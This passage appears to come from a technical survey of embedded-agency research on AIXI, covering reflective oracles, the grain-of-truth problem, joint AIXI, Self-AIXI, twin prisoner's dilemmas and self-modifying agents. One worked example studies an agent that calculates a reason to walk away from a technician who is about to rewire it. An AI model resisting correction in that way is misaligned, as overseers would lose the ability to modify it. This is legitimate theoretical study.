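Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI's own policy is uncomputable, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among its hypotheses. AIXI gives that world no probability, which means it has no grain of truth there, and the theorem that its predictions converge to the truth doesn't apply. AIXI might still play well against the second AIXI, since some computable hypothesis could happen to predict its opponent closely, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

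Adding more powerful environments to the mixture doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the environments could consult a halting oracle, an agent that averaged over all of them would have to determine which machines with a halting oracle halt. A halting oracle can determine this only for ordinary programs, so the agent would again be harder to compute than any environment in its mixture.

The difficulty appears even in matching pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power, and each has the other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither ever finishes. Even if the simulations could finish, the players could not both predict correctly and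 play to win. If the first player were certain to choose heads, the second would predict this and choose tails, but then the first would predict that and choose tails too.

### Learning in games

Game theorists had met this problem before AIXI existed. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat one game forever, starting with only beliefs about each other's strategies. The players update these beliefs by Bayes' rule and always maximize their expected payoff. Kalai and Lehrer proved that such players come close to a Nash equilibrium if each of them gave the others' actual strategies some probability at the start.

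This condition is hard to meet because the players' strategies depend on their beliefs. If the players consider only strategies in some set, their best responses to those beliefs must also belong to the set, or they will face strategies they had ruled out. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set with this property.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small set of strategies that contains a best response to any beliefs about the strategies in it. The strategies are for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the set cooperates until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the set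 no longer contains a best response to all beliefs, because it may be worth cooperating again after a defection, which no strategy in the original set does.

Before reflective oracles, the only known solutions were toy examples like this one, and several theorems suggested that larger ones might be impossible. In 2009, Hutter listed the problem among the open questions in his field.

### Answers that may be random

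Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoided the contradiction by making some predictions random. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult it. The programs can also flip coins. Each question has the form "Given input $x$, does program $T$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", and the oracle has to follow three rules:

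- If $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, the answer is always yes.
- If $T$ outputs 0 with probability greater than $1-p$, the answer is always no.
- In every other case, the answer may be random, with any odds.

If a program always outputs either 0 or 1, the oracle can answer randomly only when the program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly $p$. Its answers are less constrained for programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. The answer must be yes for any $p$ below 0.3 and no for any $p$ above 0.5, but between those values it can be either. The oracle can therefore divide the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs in any proportion.

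Suppose a program is designed to cause a contradiction. It asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. (A standard technique lets a program obtain its own source code, so it can ask about itself.) Let $q$ be the probability that the program outputs 1.

- If $q$ is greater than 1/2, the oracle must answer yes. The program then always outputs 0, so $q$ is 0, which is a contradiction.
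- If $q$ is less than 1/2, the oracle must answer no. The program then always outputs 1, so $q$ is 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If $q$ is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, as required.

So every reflective oracle must answer this question with a fair coin flip. If the question uses a threshold of 0.7 instead, the only consistent value of $q$ is 0.7, and the oracle must answer yes 30% of the time.

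The random answers also make the oracle less powerful. Leike and colleagues proved that no program can use reflective oracles to solve the halting problem, because the randomness removes the information the program would need.

### Why such oracles exist

The rules are circular because the oracle's answers depend on what programs do, which in turn depends on those answers. It isn't obvious that any set of answers can satisfy all the rules at once.

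In the example with a threshold of one half, let $y$ be the probability that the oracle answers yes. The program outputs 1 with probability $1-y$. If $y$ is less than 1/2, this probability is more than 1/2, so the rules require $y$ to be 1. If $y$ is more than 1/2, they require it to be 0. If $y$ is exactly 1/2, they allow any value from 0 to 1, so $y$ can stay at 1/2, which makes it a fixed point. An oracle limited to definite answers would have no fixed point, because the rules would change 0 to 1 and 1 to 0.

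In their general proof, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano treat every question and every program together. They use an infinite table that lists the oracle's chance of answering yes to each question and each program's chance of outputting 1. The rules assign to each table a set of acceptable corrections. This set is never empty and contains every average of its members, and the corrections remain acceptable when we take limits. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that some table is among its own acceptable corrections, and that table defines a reflective oracle.

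### Using the oracle to choose

An agent can use the same kind of question to choose between two actions. Suppose the expected values of "left" and "right", on a scale from 0 to 1, are $V_L$ and $V_R$. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{V_R - V_L + 1}{2}$$

and asks whether this probability is greater than one half. In the earlier two-hypothesis example with ten steps to go, exploring has a value of 0.56 and always going left has a value of 0.5. The program outputs 1 with probability 0.53, so the answer is yes and the agent goes right. If the two values are equal, the answer may be random, but then either action is equally good. This also deals with the ties that complicated approximations of AIXI.

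Two agents that choose this way can play matching pennies without contradiction. If the first were slightly more likely to choose heads, the second would always choose tails, and the first would then do better with tails. To be consistent, both must choose heads with probability one half, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium in a game played once. Classical game theory must start with a list of the players, but these agents can treat other players as ordinary parts of the world, like rocks or clouds.

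### Reflective AIXI

In the same year, *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) applied the idea to AIXI. It replaced the ordinary programs in AIXI's mixture with programs that can flip coins and consult a reflective oracle. The new agent can run on a machine with the same oracle, so it is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, and those worlds can contain other agents like it.

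Leike and colleagues used this construction to solve the grain-of-truth problem for a very large class of environments. They proved that a program with the oracle can compute both the agent's mixture of hypotheses and an optimal policy for any environment in the class, so such a program can run the whole agent. An environment that contains several of these agents is therefore one of the hypotheses to which each agent assigns nonzero probability. The class also includes every ordinary computable environment, so it covers all the worlds that AIXI could learn about.

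They also showed that a reflective oracle can be limit computable. Their procedure searches through partial oracles:

1. List all the possible questions in a fixed order.
2. At level $k$, consider tables that answer the first $k$ questions, with each probability rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$.
3. Run the programs in those questions for $k$ steps, and reject any table that already breaks the rules.
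4. Extend a surviving table to level $k+1$, or go back a level if no extension survives.

The search can always continue, because a reflective oracle exists and its rounded versions pass every check. Each level has finitely many tables, so the search can return to that level only finitely many times, and the answers eventually settle.

This makes reflective AIXI easier to approximate, in theory, than AIXI seems to be. In their paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter point out that reflective AIXI has an anytime algorithm, a better result than anyone has proved for exact AIXI. They call it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. But the proof gives no useful rate of convergence, so it doesn't make reflective AIXI practical.

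### Playing an unknown game

A grain of truth doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to play well if they also have to learn the rules. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies. The first repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins one third. The second could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads. But both players have dogmatic priors that lead them to expect ruin if they deviate, so neither changes strategy.

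Thompson sampling avoids this by exploring more. Leike and colleagues proved that agents using it converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable game. More precisely, for any margin $\varepsilon$, the probability that an agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response to the others approaches 1 over time. The agents don't have to know the rules, or even that other agents exist. The result also holds for limit-computable versions of the agents.

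An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that two agents using Thompson sampling may never learn to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defecting forever is also an equilibrium. Their priors and chance determine which equilibrium they reach. The agents may also respond badly to moves that nobody makes, since they cannot learn about them.

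The theorem also shares a weakness with other guarantees for Thompson sampling, which is that it can hold even when exploration does permanent damage. If two robots wreck their shared warehouse while exploring and can never earn a reward again, anything they do afterwards counts as a best response, because no action could earn them more.

### The 2025 extension

Leike and colleagues also claimed in 2016 that their class satisfied Kalai and Lehrer's conditions for players who know the game but not each other's strategies. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2016 paper did not prove this or construct the necessary class of strategies. The 2025 paper, whose co-authors include Leike and Taylor, provides both the proof and the construction.

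The construction gives each player a belief that covers every strategy a program with the oracle can compute. Wyeth and colleagues proved that both this belief and a best response to it can be among those strategies. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that in a repeated game with computable payoffs, the players' behavior eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players don't need artificial exploration, and they don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, which the 2016 paper had said was necessary.

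In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next round end up choosing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a player who maximizes expected payoff never needs to randomize. Wyeth and colleagues contrast this result with the start of a game of rock, paper, scissors, where a player who has usually seen an opponent choose rock would sensibly choose paper and has no reason to randomize evenly just because that is the equilibrium. The theorem explains how players could learn to play an equilibrium, without assuming they do so from the start.

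An impossibility theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young seems to rule this out. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if both choices have exactly the same expected value. If somebody adds a small random amount to each payoff, exact ties have probability zero, so the players stop randomizing. They must then either fail to predict each other or ignore a chance to exploit a predictable opponent.

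Wyeth and colleagues answer that this kind of change takes the game outside their setting, which includes only countably many games and strategies and doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued payoffs. They add that the oracle can create the necessary ties. Some programs in each player's mixture never produce an output, and the oracle can fill in their missing probabilities so that heads and tails have exactly the same expected value. This is a valid answer to the theorem, but it's hard to see what would create such ties for real players.

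John Nachbar's impossibility results assume that for every random strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that always takes an action the random one takes reasonably often. The oracle class violates this assumption. One of its random strategies uses the oracle at step $t$ to predict program number $t$ on the list of all programs, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class appears somewhere on the list, and at the corresponding step it takes an action that the random strategy never takes.

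### What the oracle leaves unsolved

AIXI cannot consider agents as powerful as itself, but a version with reflective oracles can. This version keeps Bayes' rule, the preference for simple programs and the maximization of expected reward, and changes only the machines that run the programs. However, it adds the assumption that all the players consult the same oracle.

Suppose two robots meet once in a corridor, and each gets a reward of 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. *Reflective Oracles*, by Fallenstein and colleagues, proves that for every equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. A shared oracle therefore settles in advance which equilibrium the robots play. If it leads to keeping left, they pass each other safely. But if one robot has an oracle that leads to keeping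 left and the other has one that leads to keeping right, they collide, although each oracle is consistent on its own terms.

Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is critical and hard to justify for real people. They speculate that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture, or for the parts of a single mind.

There is also no privileged oracle. Every probability distribution, including ones that no ordinary program can approximate, is computable with the help of some reflective oracle. So "reflective AIXI" refers to a family of agents, and someone has to choose the oracle, just as they have to choose AIXI's reference machine. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether reflective oracles have a special place among the possible solutions to the grain-of-truth problem.

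The agent still has unlimited computation, which Wyeth and Hutter call its main serious limitation. They say it isn't clear how such an agent would treat self-improvement, and they regard this as an interesting research question.

### Does it help with the anvil?

Reflective AIXI can represent damage to another agent better than AIXI can. Its hypothesis class includes any modification of a reflective AIXI that a program with the oracle can carry out, so one hypothesis could describe a second reflective AIXI that plans perfectly until an anvil falls on it and then acts at random. Bensinger had complained that AIXI could watch an identical machine being crushed without understanding that the machine reasoned as it did. Reflective AIXI can at least represent the other machine as reasoning the same way it does.

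The agent still can't apply this thought to itself. Leike and colleagues describe its actions as "only contextual", because each hypothesis assigns probabilities to percepts given the actions, but not to the actions themselves. Like AIXI, the agent plans as if it will choose the best action at every future step.

With the oracle, a program could simulate the agent's own hardware to calculate the robot's movements. If the program ignores the actions the agent sends, it predicts the same rewards for all of them, so it can't discourage the agent from dropping the anvil. Other programs do discourage it, because in them the agent's actions matter until the hardware breaks. But ordinary AIXI already has hypotheses like these, including environment H and the environments with corrupted actions in Wyeth's theorem.

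The oracle also fills in the missing probability that could represent AIXI's death. If a program stops producing percepts when the anvil falls, the oracle supplies the percepts that follow. These could carry a reward of 0 forever, which would affect the agent's choices just as death would, but they could also carry a reward of 1. Reflective AIXI can still predict a black image and no reward after the anvil falls, but only from programs that explicitly produce them.

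The Cartesian separation comes from AIXI's design, and reflective oracles don't require it. The agents in *Reflective Oracles* are ordinary parts of the program that describes their world. They evaluate an action by working out what would happen if their decision procedure produced it. Such a program could include later runs of the same procedure and an anvil that prevents them, so the agent could count the loss of its future choices as a drawback. But these agents make only one choice, and somebody has to give them a model of each action's consequences. Reflective AIXI learns its model from experience, but it again places the agent's choices outside the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) uses reflective oracles without that separation, for agents that have to predict both their own actions and their percepts.

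## Repair by having the agent predict its own actions

AIXI's hypotheses, with or without a reflective oracle, take the agent's actions as given and predict only the percepts. Another way to repair AIXI is to have the agent try to predict the whole history as a single sequence, $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots$, including its own actions. Some of its hypotheses would then describe a world with a particular kind of agent in it, and the agent's own past actions would be evidence for or against them.

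### Existential despair

In his 2011 blog post *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Paul Christiano gave an early reason to worry about how an AIXI-like agent would explain its own actions. He imagined a computer running an approximation of AIXI inside an indestructible box, which rules out the anvil problem. One wire brings percepts in and another carries actions out. The agent has worked out the laws of physics, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. In the first, its actions set the voltage on the output wire and physics determines the rest. In the second, physics determines everything, including that voltage, because the computer is a physical object too. The second hypothesis's program receives the agent's actions as input but ignores them.

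The second program is shorter because it doesn't need to specify where the output wire is and how the actions override it. Christiano assumed a saving of 10,000 bits and thought the true figure would probably be higher. The second program then starts with $2^{10000}$ times as much weight as the first, and no percept can change this ratio, because both programs predict the same percepts.

Under the second hypothesis, all actions lead to the same reward, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. The first hypothesis doesn't determine the choice either, because many others have lengths between the two. In Christiano's example of one, physics determines everything, except that the agent gets a large reward if it ever outputs a certain string of 19 bits. If that exception takes 100 bits to describe, this hypothesis has $2^{9900}$ times the weight of the first. The agent would try the string, fail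 to get the reward, and move on to the next hypothesis of the same kind. Christiano expected its behavior to be completely erratic.

A commenter objected that for every program that rewards a string, another program of the same length punishes it, so the two should cancel. Christiano had already called it outlandishly unlikely that all the strange hypotheses would cancel. Exact cancellation would require a reference machine on which the paired programs have equal lengths. If their lengths differed by even one bit, the remainder would outweigh the first hypothesis by an enormous factor.

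Cole Wyeth later replied under the post that AIXI's preference for simplicity applies differently to actions and percepts. Each hypothesis receives the actions as inputs, so it doesn't have to explain them and gains no advantage by deriving them from physics. He concluded that the worry applies mainly to agents that predict their own actions, and to cases where something corrupts the actions.

This reply works better for AIXI itself than for an approximation. Christiano's second hypothesis also predicts the actions with nothing added, because it simulates all of physics, including the computer. But no program can compute AIXI's policy, so a program that derived AIXI's actions from physics would eventually get some of them wrong. An approximation is computable, so the second hypothesis could predict its actions exactly.

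Christiano thought an approximation might still avoid despair because it can't simulate itself. It could check at almost every step that the first hypothesis gives the right voltage on the output wire, but it would have time to check the second at only a few steps. The first hypothesis would lose most of this advantage if the agent could observe its own circuits, since the agent would then see the physical causes of the voltage. Christiano considered it very fragile to rely on an agent's failure to realize something to make it behave well.

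### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to build an agent that predicts its own actions is to apply Solomonoff induction to the whole sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that it would fail, and this assumption motivated the development of reflective AIXI, but nobody seems to have analyzed joint AIXI in detail before 2025.

To choose an action, joint AIXI needs the probability of each percept given that action. It gets this from Solomonoff's $M$, now applied to actions and percepts together:

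$$P(e_t \mid h\,a_t) = \frac{M(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{M(h\,a_t)}$$

Here $h$ is the history before step $t$. When the agent considers an action, it now gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted that action, so it treats its own choice as evidence about the world.

In the earlier two-hypothesis example, "left" pays 0.5, and "right" pays 1 in environment B, which has a probability of 0.2, and nothing in A. Suppose the agent also believes that agents like itself go right 10% of the time in A and 90% of the time in B. The probability of B given that it goes right is then

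$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69.$$

With one step left, AIXI expects 0.2 from "right" and goes left. Joint AIXI expects 0.69 and goes right.

Joint AIXI's own policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the usual theorem that its predictions converge to the truth doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore studied the worst case, where an adversary chooses the actions. In their test environment, each action is 0 or 1 and the percept is a reward equal to the action. AIXI's predictions converge to this rule whatever the actions are. But using a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the next reward matching the action doesn't converge to 1.

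Applying Solomonoff's normalization to $M$, so that no probability is missing, removes this failure. Wyeth and Hutter proved that joint AIXI then learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

Together, the two theorems show that without normalization, the agent learns that a mismatched percept is very unlikely compared with a matching one. But it keeps returning to a substantial probability that no percept will come at all. For example, it might give the matching percept a probability of 0.7 and the mismatched one 0.001, leaving 0.299 for no percept. Normalizing raises the matching percept's probability to about 0.999.

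Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to noisy environments, though this is an open problem. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the bad sequences itself, since any such sequence must be uncomputable. In the copying environment, the best policy is to choose 1 every time. That sequence is computable, so an agent that settled on it would learn the rule, but nobody has shown that joint AIXI does. Wyeth and Hutter think these technical difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to make actions an input. This Cartesian separation made it much easier to prove things about AIXI's learning.

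### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a different agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. Like AIXI, it has a mixture of environments, but it also has a separate mixture of policies. These policies are hypotheses about how the agent itself behaves, and it updates their weights as it observes its own actions.

AIXI's equation selects the best action at the current step and at every later step. Self-AIXI selects only the current action and uses its mixture of policies to predict its later ones. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that human planning is similar, because people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow.

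The agent's predictions about itself can then change what it does. With ten steps to go in the two-hypothesis example, AIXI tries "right" because it plans to use what it learns. Suppose Self-AIXI predicts that it will normally go left, but that if "right" turns out to be rewarding, it will keep going right with probability $q$. Trying "right" is then worth $4.7 + 0.9q$, and staying left is worth 5. An agent that is sure it would act on the discovery gets AIXI's value of 5.6 and explores. If $q$ is below one third, the agent doesn't explore, because it predicts that it is too unlikely to use the information, and it may never find out whether that prediction was wrong.

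In more favorable cases, the agent corrects its view of itself. Each choice improves on the behavior it had predicted and becomes part of the history, so the mixture of policies can learn this pattern and predict further improvements. Similarly, in DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, a network learns to predict the moves that the program's search selects.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behavior converges to AIXI's. Their argument requires the mixture of policies to give some weight to Self-AIXI's own policy, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that Catt and colleagues didn't prove this. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a mixture that meets the requirement, as did Meulemans and colleagues. Kim and Lee instead had the agent occasionally act at random. They adapted their proof for AIQI to show that this version is eventually near-optimal,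 without the assumptions in the original proof that they consider unjustified. In the example above, the agent would eventually learn from its random actions how it behaves after "right" brings a reward.

Self-AIXI has a model of itself, but it keeps that model separate from its model of the environment. Its actions change only its beliefs about its policy, and its percepts change only its beliefs about the environment. If another robot runs the same program, Self-AIXI can't use its beliefs about its own policy to predict that robot.

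### Beliefs about whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, which Meulemans and colleagues at Google published in November 2025 with Hutter as a co-author, combines the two sets of beliefs. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which describes the agent and everything around it. If $w(\lambda \mid h)$ is the weight of universe $\lambda$ after history $h$, taking action $a$ changes the weight to

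$$w(\lambda \mid h\,a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

where $\rho$ is the weighted mixture of all the universes. A universe that gave the action twice the probability that the mixture did doubles its weight. The next percept then updates the weights in the same way.

Joint AIXI also has beliefs like these, but its hypotheses don't include its own behavior. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this problem by using either reflective oracles or a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that the programs in its hypotheses can query. With either one, the true universe, including the agent, has a positive prior weight, so the agent's predictions of its own actions and its percepts converge to the truth.

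The main benefit is that the agent can reason about other agents that resemble it. Two AI systems may be copies of the same model, and two animals may share genes. Agents may also arrive independently at similar solutions to the same problem. Meulemans and colleagues measure how strongly a universe's policy $\pi$ and environment $\nu$ go together in the agent's beliefs by

$$S = \log \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

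This quantity is zero when the prior treats the policy and the environment as independent. If it is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like one that keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world.

Meulemans and colleagues proved that a Solomonoff prior over universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment. Suppose the agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe and another robot runs the same program. Describing the two separately takes 2,000 bits, but describing one and adding an instruction to copy it takes only slightly more than 1,000. Universes that contain similar agents are therefore simpler, so the prior gives them more weight.

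This can help with prediction, because an agent that has never seen the other robot in some situation can base its prediction on what it would do there itself. Meulemans and colleagues proved that predictions that use these connections are at least as good as predictions that ignore them on average over universes weighted by the agent's prior, though not necessarily in every universe.

### Playing against a twin

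In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Let $p$ be the probability that the twin makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is worth $3p$, because the agent gets 3 if the twin matches it and 0 otherwise. Defecting is worth

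$$1 \times p + 5 \times (1-p) = 5 - 4p.$$

Cooperating is better when $3p > 5 - 4p$, or when $p$ is greater than 5/7 (about 71%). An agent facing an exact copy has $p = 1$, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. If $p$ is 0.8, it compares 2.4 with 1.8 and still cooperates, but at 0.5 it compares 1.5 with 3 and defects.

The agent's beliefs about universes determine $p$. Suppose it gives probability $s$ to the other player being an exact copy, and otherwise expects that player to choose by flipping a fair coin. If its own choice doesn't affect $s$, then $p = s + (1-s)/2$, and cooperating is better when $s$ is greater than 3/7. So the agent can cooperate even when it thinks the other player is probably not a copy.

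Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory tells it to consider only what the action would bring about. In the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, a causal agent would update its beliefs about universes on percepts but not on its own actions. Its prediction of the twin's behavior would then not depend on its own action, so it would defect.

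Evidential agents can therefore settle into behavior that classical game theory rules out. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect. Meulemans and colleagues define two alternatives to Nash equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent correctly predicts what happens and responds optimally to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are connected with the others'. An embedded equilibrium uses the true similarities between the agents instead of their individual beliefs. In repeated games where every player sees all the moves, agents with a grain of truth converge to approximately a subjective embedded equilibrium. Convergence to an embedded equilibrium requires additional conditions.

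### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist would say that the agent is confusing evidence with influence. The twin makes its choice separately, and nothing the agent does can change it. Let $q$ be the probability that the twin cooperates. For a causal reasoner, this is the same number whichever action it is considering. Cooperating is then worth $3q$ and defecting is worth

$$5q + 1 \times (1-q) = 1 + 4q,$$

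so defecting is better by $1 + q$, whatever $q$ is. On this view, the agent's cooperation is good news about the twin, but the agent pays for the news and gets nothing in return.

The usual reply is that two evidential copies get 3 each, while two causal copies get 1 each. Exact copies make the same choice, so the calculation above includes outcomes that can't happen. A causal theorist can answer that the evidential agent does better only because its twin cooperates, and that it would have got 5 by defecting against that twin. The two sides disagree about what it means to evaluate an action the agent won't take, and the mathematics of prediction doesn't resolve that.

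The objection is more persuasive when the connection is weaker. In the joint AIXI example, the agent goes right partly because doing so raises the probability it assigns to B. With only one step and no other agent, its choice can't change whether it is in A or B. A causal reasoner would treat an inclination it had already noticed in itself as evidence, but not the choice it was still making.

Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for using evidential reasoning. It makes new forms of cooperation possible, and it fits today's large predictive models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily calculate the effects of interventions. The first reason would persuade somebody who wants cooperative agents, and the second is about convenience, but a causal theorist could accept both and still deny that cooperating with the twin is rational.

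The agent can also be wrong about its twin and never find out. Suppose it plays repeatedly against a simple machine that always cooperates, but believes the machine will defect whenever the agent defects. The agent cooperates, gets 3 per round as predicted, and never learns that it could get 5 by defecting. This resembles the dogmatic prior, where the agent never tests the belief that keeps it obedient. A subjective embedded equilibrium allows such mistakes because it requires correct predictions only about what actually happens.

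### What remains of the separation

The framework includes two kinds of agent, which differ in how they use predictions of their own actions. One kind plans every future step, as AIXI does, without using these predictions. It may believe that an anvil would make its later actions random, but it still calculates as if it will choose the best action at each step. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary agent could behave identically if its only hypothesis were the environment that the self-predicting agent's mixture implies, although the two agents would hold different beliefs.

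The other kind, like Self-AIXI, plans only one or a few steps ahead and uses its model of itself to predict its later actions. In the earlier example, a technician is about to rewire a robot so that it always chooses "left". AIXI expects a reward of 10 over the next ten steps but will get only 5. Suppose an agent that plans one step ahead gives 90% of its weight to universes in which rewired robots choose "left", and expects to keep choosing "right" in the rest. It expects $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 10 = 5.5$ if it lets the technician continue, so it has a reason to walk away. Self-AIXI could reach the same conclusion, because its policies can also describe a robot that behaves differently after the technician's visit. Unlike AIXI, both agents can represent damage to their own decision-making.

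Agents that predict their own actions still need some evidence about what rewiring does. An agent that has only ever seen itself choose well may expect to go on choosing well, just as AIXI comes to expect that it will survive. An agent with beliefs about whole universes has an advantage, because seeing a technician rewire a similar robot can change its predictions about its own actions.

Other parts of the Cartesian separation remain. Each universe must produce a sequence of alternating actions and percepts, so the boundary between the agent and everything else is fixed in advance. Reward still arrives as part of a percept. As with AIXI, the universe doesn't change while the agent computes its next action, and the agent assumes that its memory of the history is accurate.

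## Replacing AIXI with agents that are part of the world

Agents that use reflective oracles or self-prediction still alternate between actions and percepts, as AIXI does, so they affect the world only through the actions they choose. A physical machine also affects the world by holding a particular program in its memory and giving off heat as it runs. Some researchers concluded that a theory of real agents needs a different starting point.

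### The mind reader

Nate Soares of MIRI made this case in *Failures of an embodied AIXI*. He accepted that AIXI captures a very general notion of intelligence. His main objection was that AIXI can't modify itself, because its definition assumes that it will always remain AIXI. A machine that improves itself has to acquire new hardware and change its design while keeping its goals stable, and AIXI's equation provides no way to study this.

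Soares designed a game in which this limitation reduces the agent's reward. A robot called Rob runs AIXI*tl*, the bounded version of AIXI. Rob starts in the left of two cells with cargo worth $1, and another robot, Omega, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. After five steps, Rob's score is the value of everything that robots in the left cell are carrying.

Omega will trade its cargo for Rob's if Rob has visibly committed itself to the trade. Omega can't simulate a program as large as AIXI*tl*, so it reads the first eight registers of Rob's memory. It looks there for a short program that will certainly drop Rob's cargo at the next step. Rob can win as follows:

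1. Move to the right cell.
2. Write the required program into its own registers.
3. Drop the $1 while Omega drops the $100.
4. Pick up the $100.
5. Return to the left cell.

A small fixed program can do this, but AIXI*tl* never gets the $100, however often it plays. It can only choose what goes into Rob's output register, so it can't replace its own program with the one Omega wants to see. Soares concluded that Hutter's optimality result for AIXI*tl* doesn't apply to a machine inside the world, where a much smaller program can do better.

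In a second game, nobody reads any code. Rob and Omega get 2 each if they cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but working out how takes a lot of computation, which heats Rob up. A cautious Omega defects whenever Rob gets hot, and then both get 1. Rob could avoid heavy computation and collect 2, but AIXI*tl* in Rob's place runs through a vast number of programs at every step and can't decide to stop, so it gets 1.

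One commenter found a way for AIXI*tl* to win the first game if each of its actions is a complete new program for the robot. The robot saves a backup of AIXI*tl*, runs the new program until it finishes, and then reloads the backup. Omega checks only eight registers, so the backup can be stored in another one. From AIXI*tl*'s point of view, it is still sending actions and receiving percepts. The commenter conceded that this AIXI*tl* has no control over its backup and still doesn't understand that it might die.

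Another commenter, Alex Mennen, argued that the winning program succeeds because its author knew the rules of the game. Without that knowledge, an agent that could overwrite its own code would probably replace itself with something useless before it learned anything. Soares agreed that somebody could probably make a self-modifying variant of AIXI*tl* work, but thought it made more sense to study self-modification with a model designed for it.

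Cole Wyeth doubts that such games matter much in practice. He compares Omega to a doctor who will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern. Most people would fail that test too, because they can't choose how their neurons fire. They can direct their attention, though, and Wyeth suggests giving an AIXI approximation a similar ability by letting it choose which calculations to run in a mental workspace.

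These replies weaken the games as evidence against AIXI, since a designer who expects Omega can add the missing output channel. But the designer has to know which of the machine's physical effects will matter, and AIXI's theory can't help with that because it takes the channels as given.

### From a protected program to bits on a tape

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already proposed a definition without any fixed channels. They reached it in three steps.

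They began by combining Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure with Stuart Russell's "bounded optimality", which defines the optimal agent as the best program that a particular computer can run. The resulting agent has limited time and memory, and at each step it outputs an action and the program it will use next. It can therefore rewrite itself, but nothing else can.

In the next version, called "space-embedded", the agent proposes its next program, but the environment determines what that program will be. An anvil, a magnet or an engineer can now change how the agent thinks, and the agent can in principle predict such changes. The Cartesian separation remains in one respect, because a separate computer with unlimited computing power still runs the agent's program and returns the result instantly.

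The last version, the "space-time-embedded" agent, removes that computer and has the environment itself run the agent. If we picture the world as a Turing machine, the agent is a string of bits on one of its tapes, and the machine treats that tape like any other. How much the agent can compute depends on how the world works, so the definition no longer needs a time limit.

Let $\pi_1$ be the initial string, $\pi_t$ the contents of the agent's part of the tape at step $t$, and $\pi_{<t}$ everything that part has contained before step $t$. The best agent is

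$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

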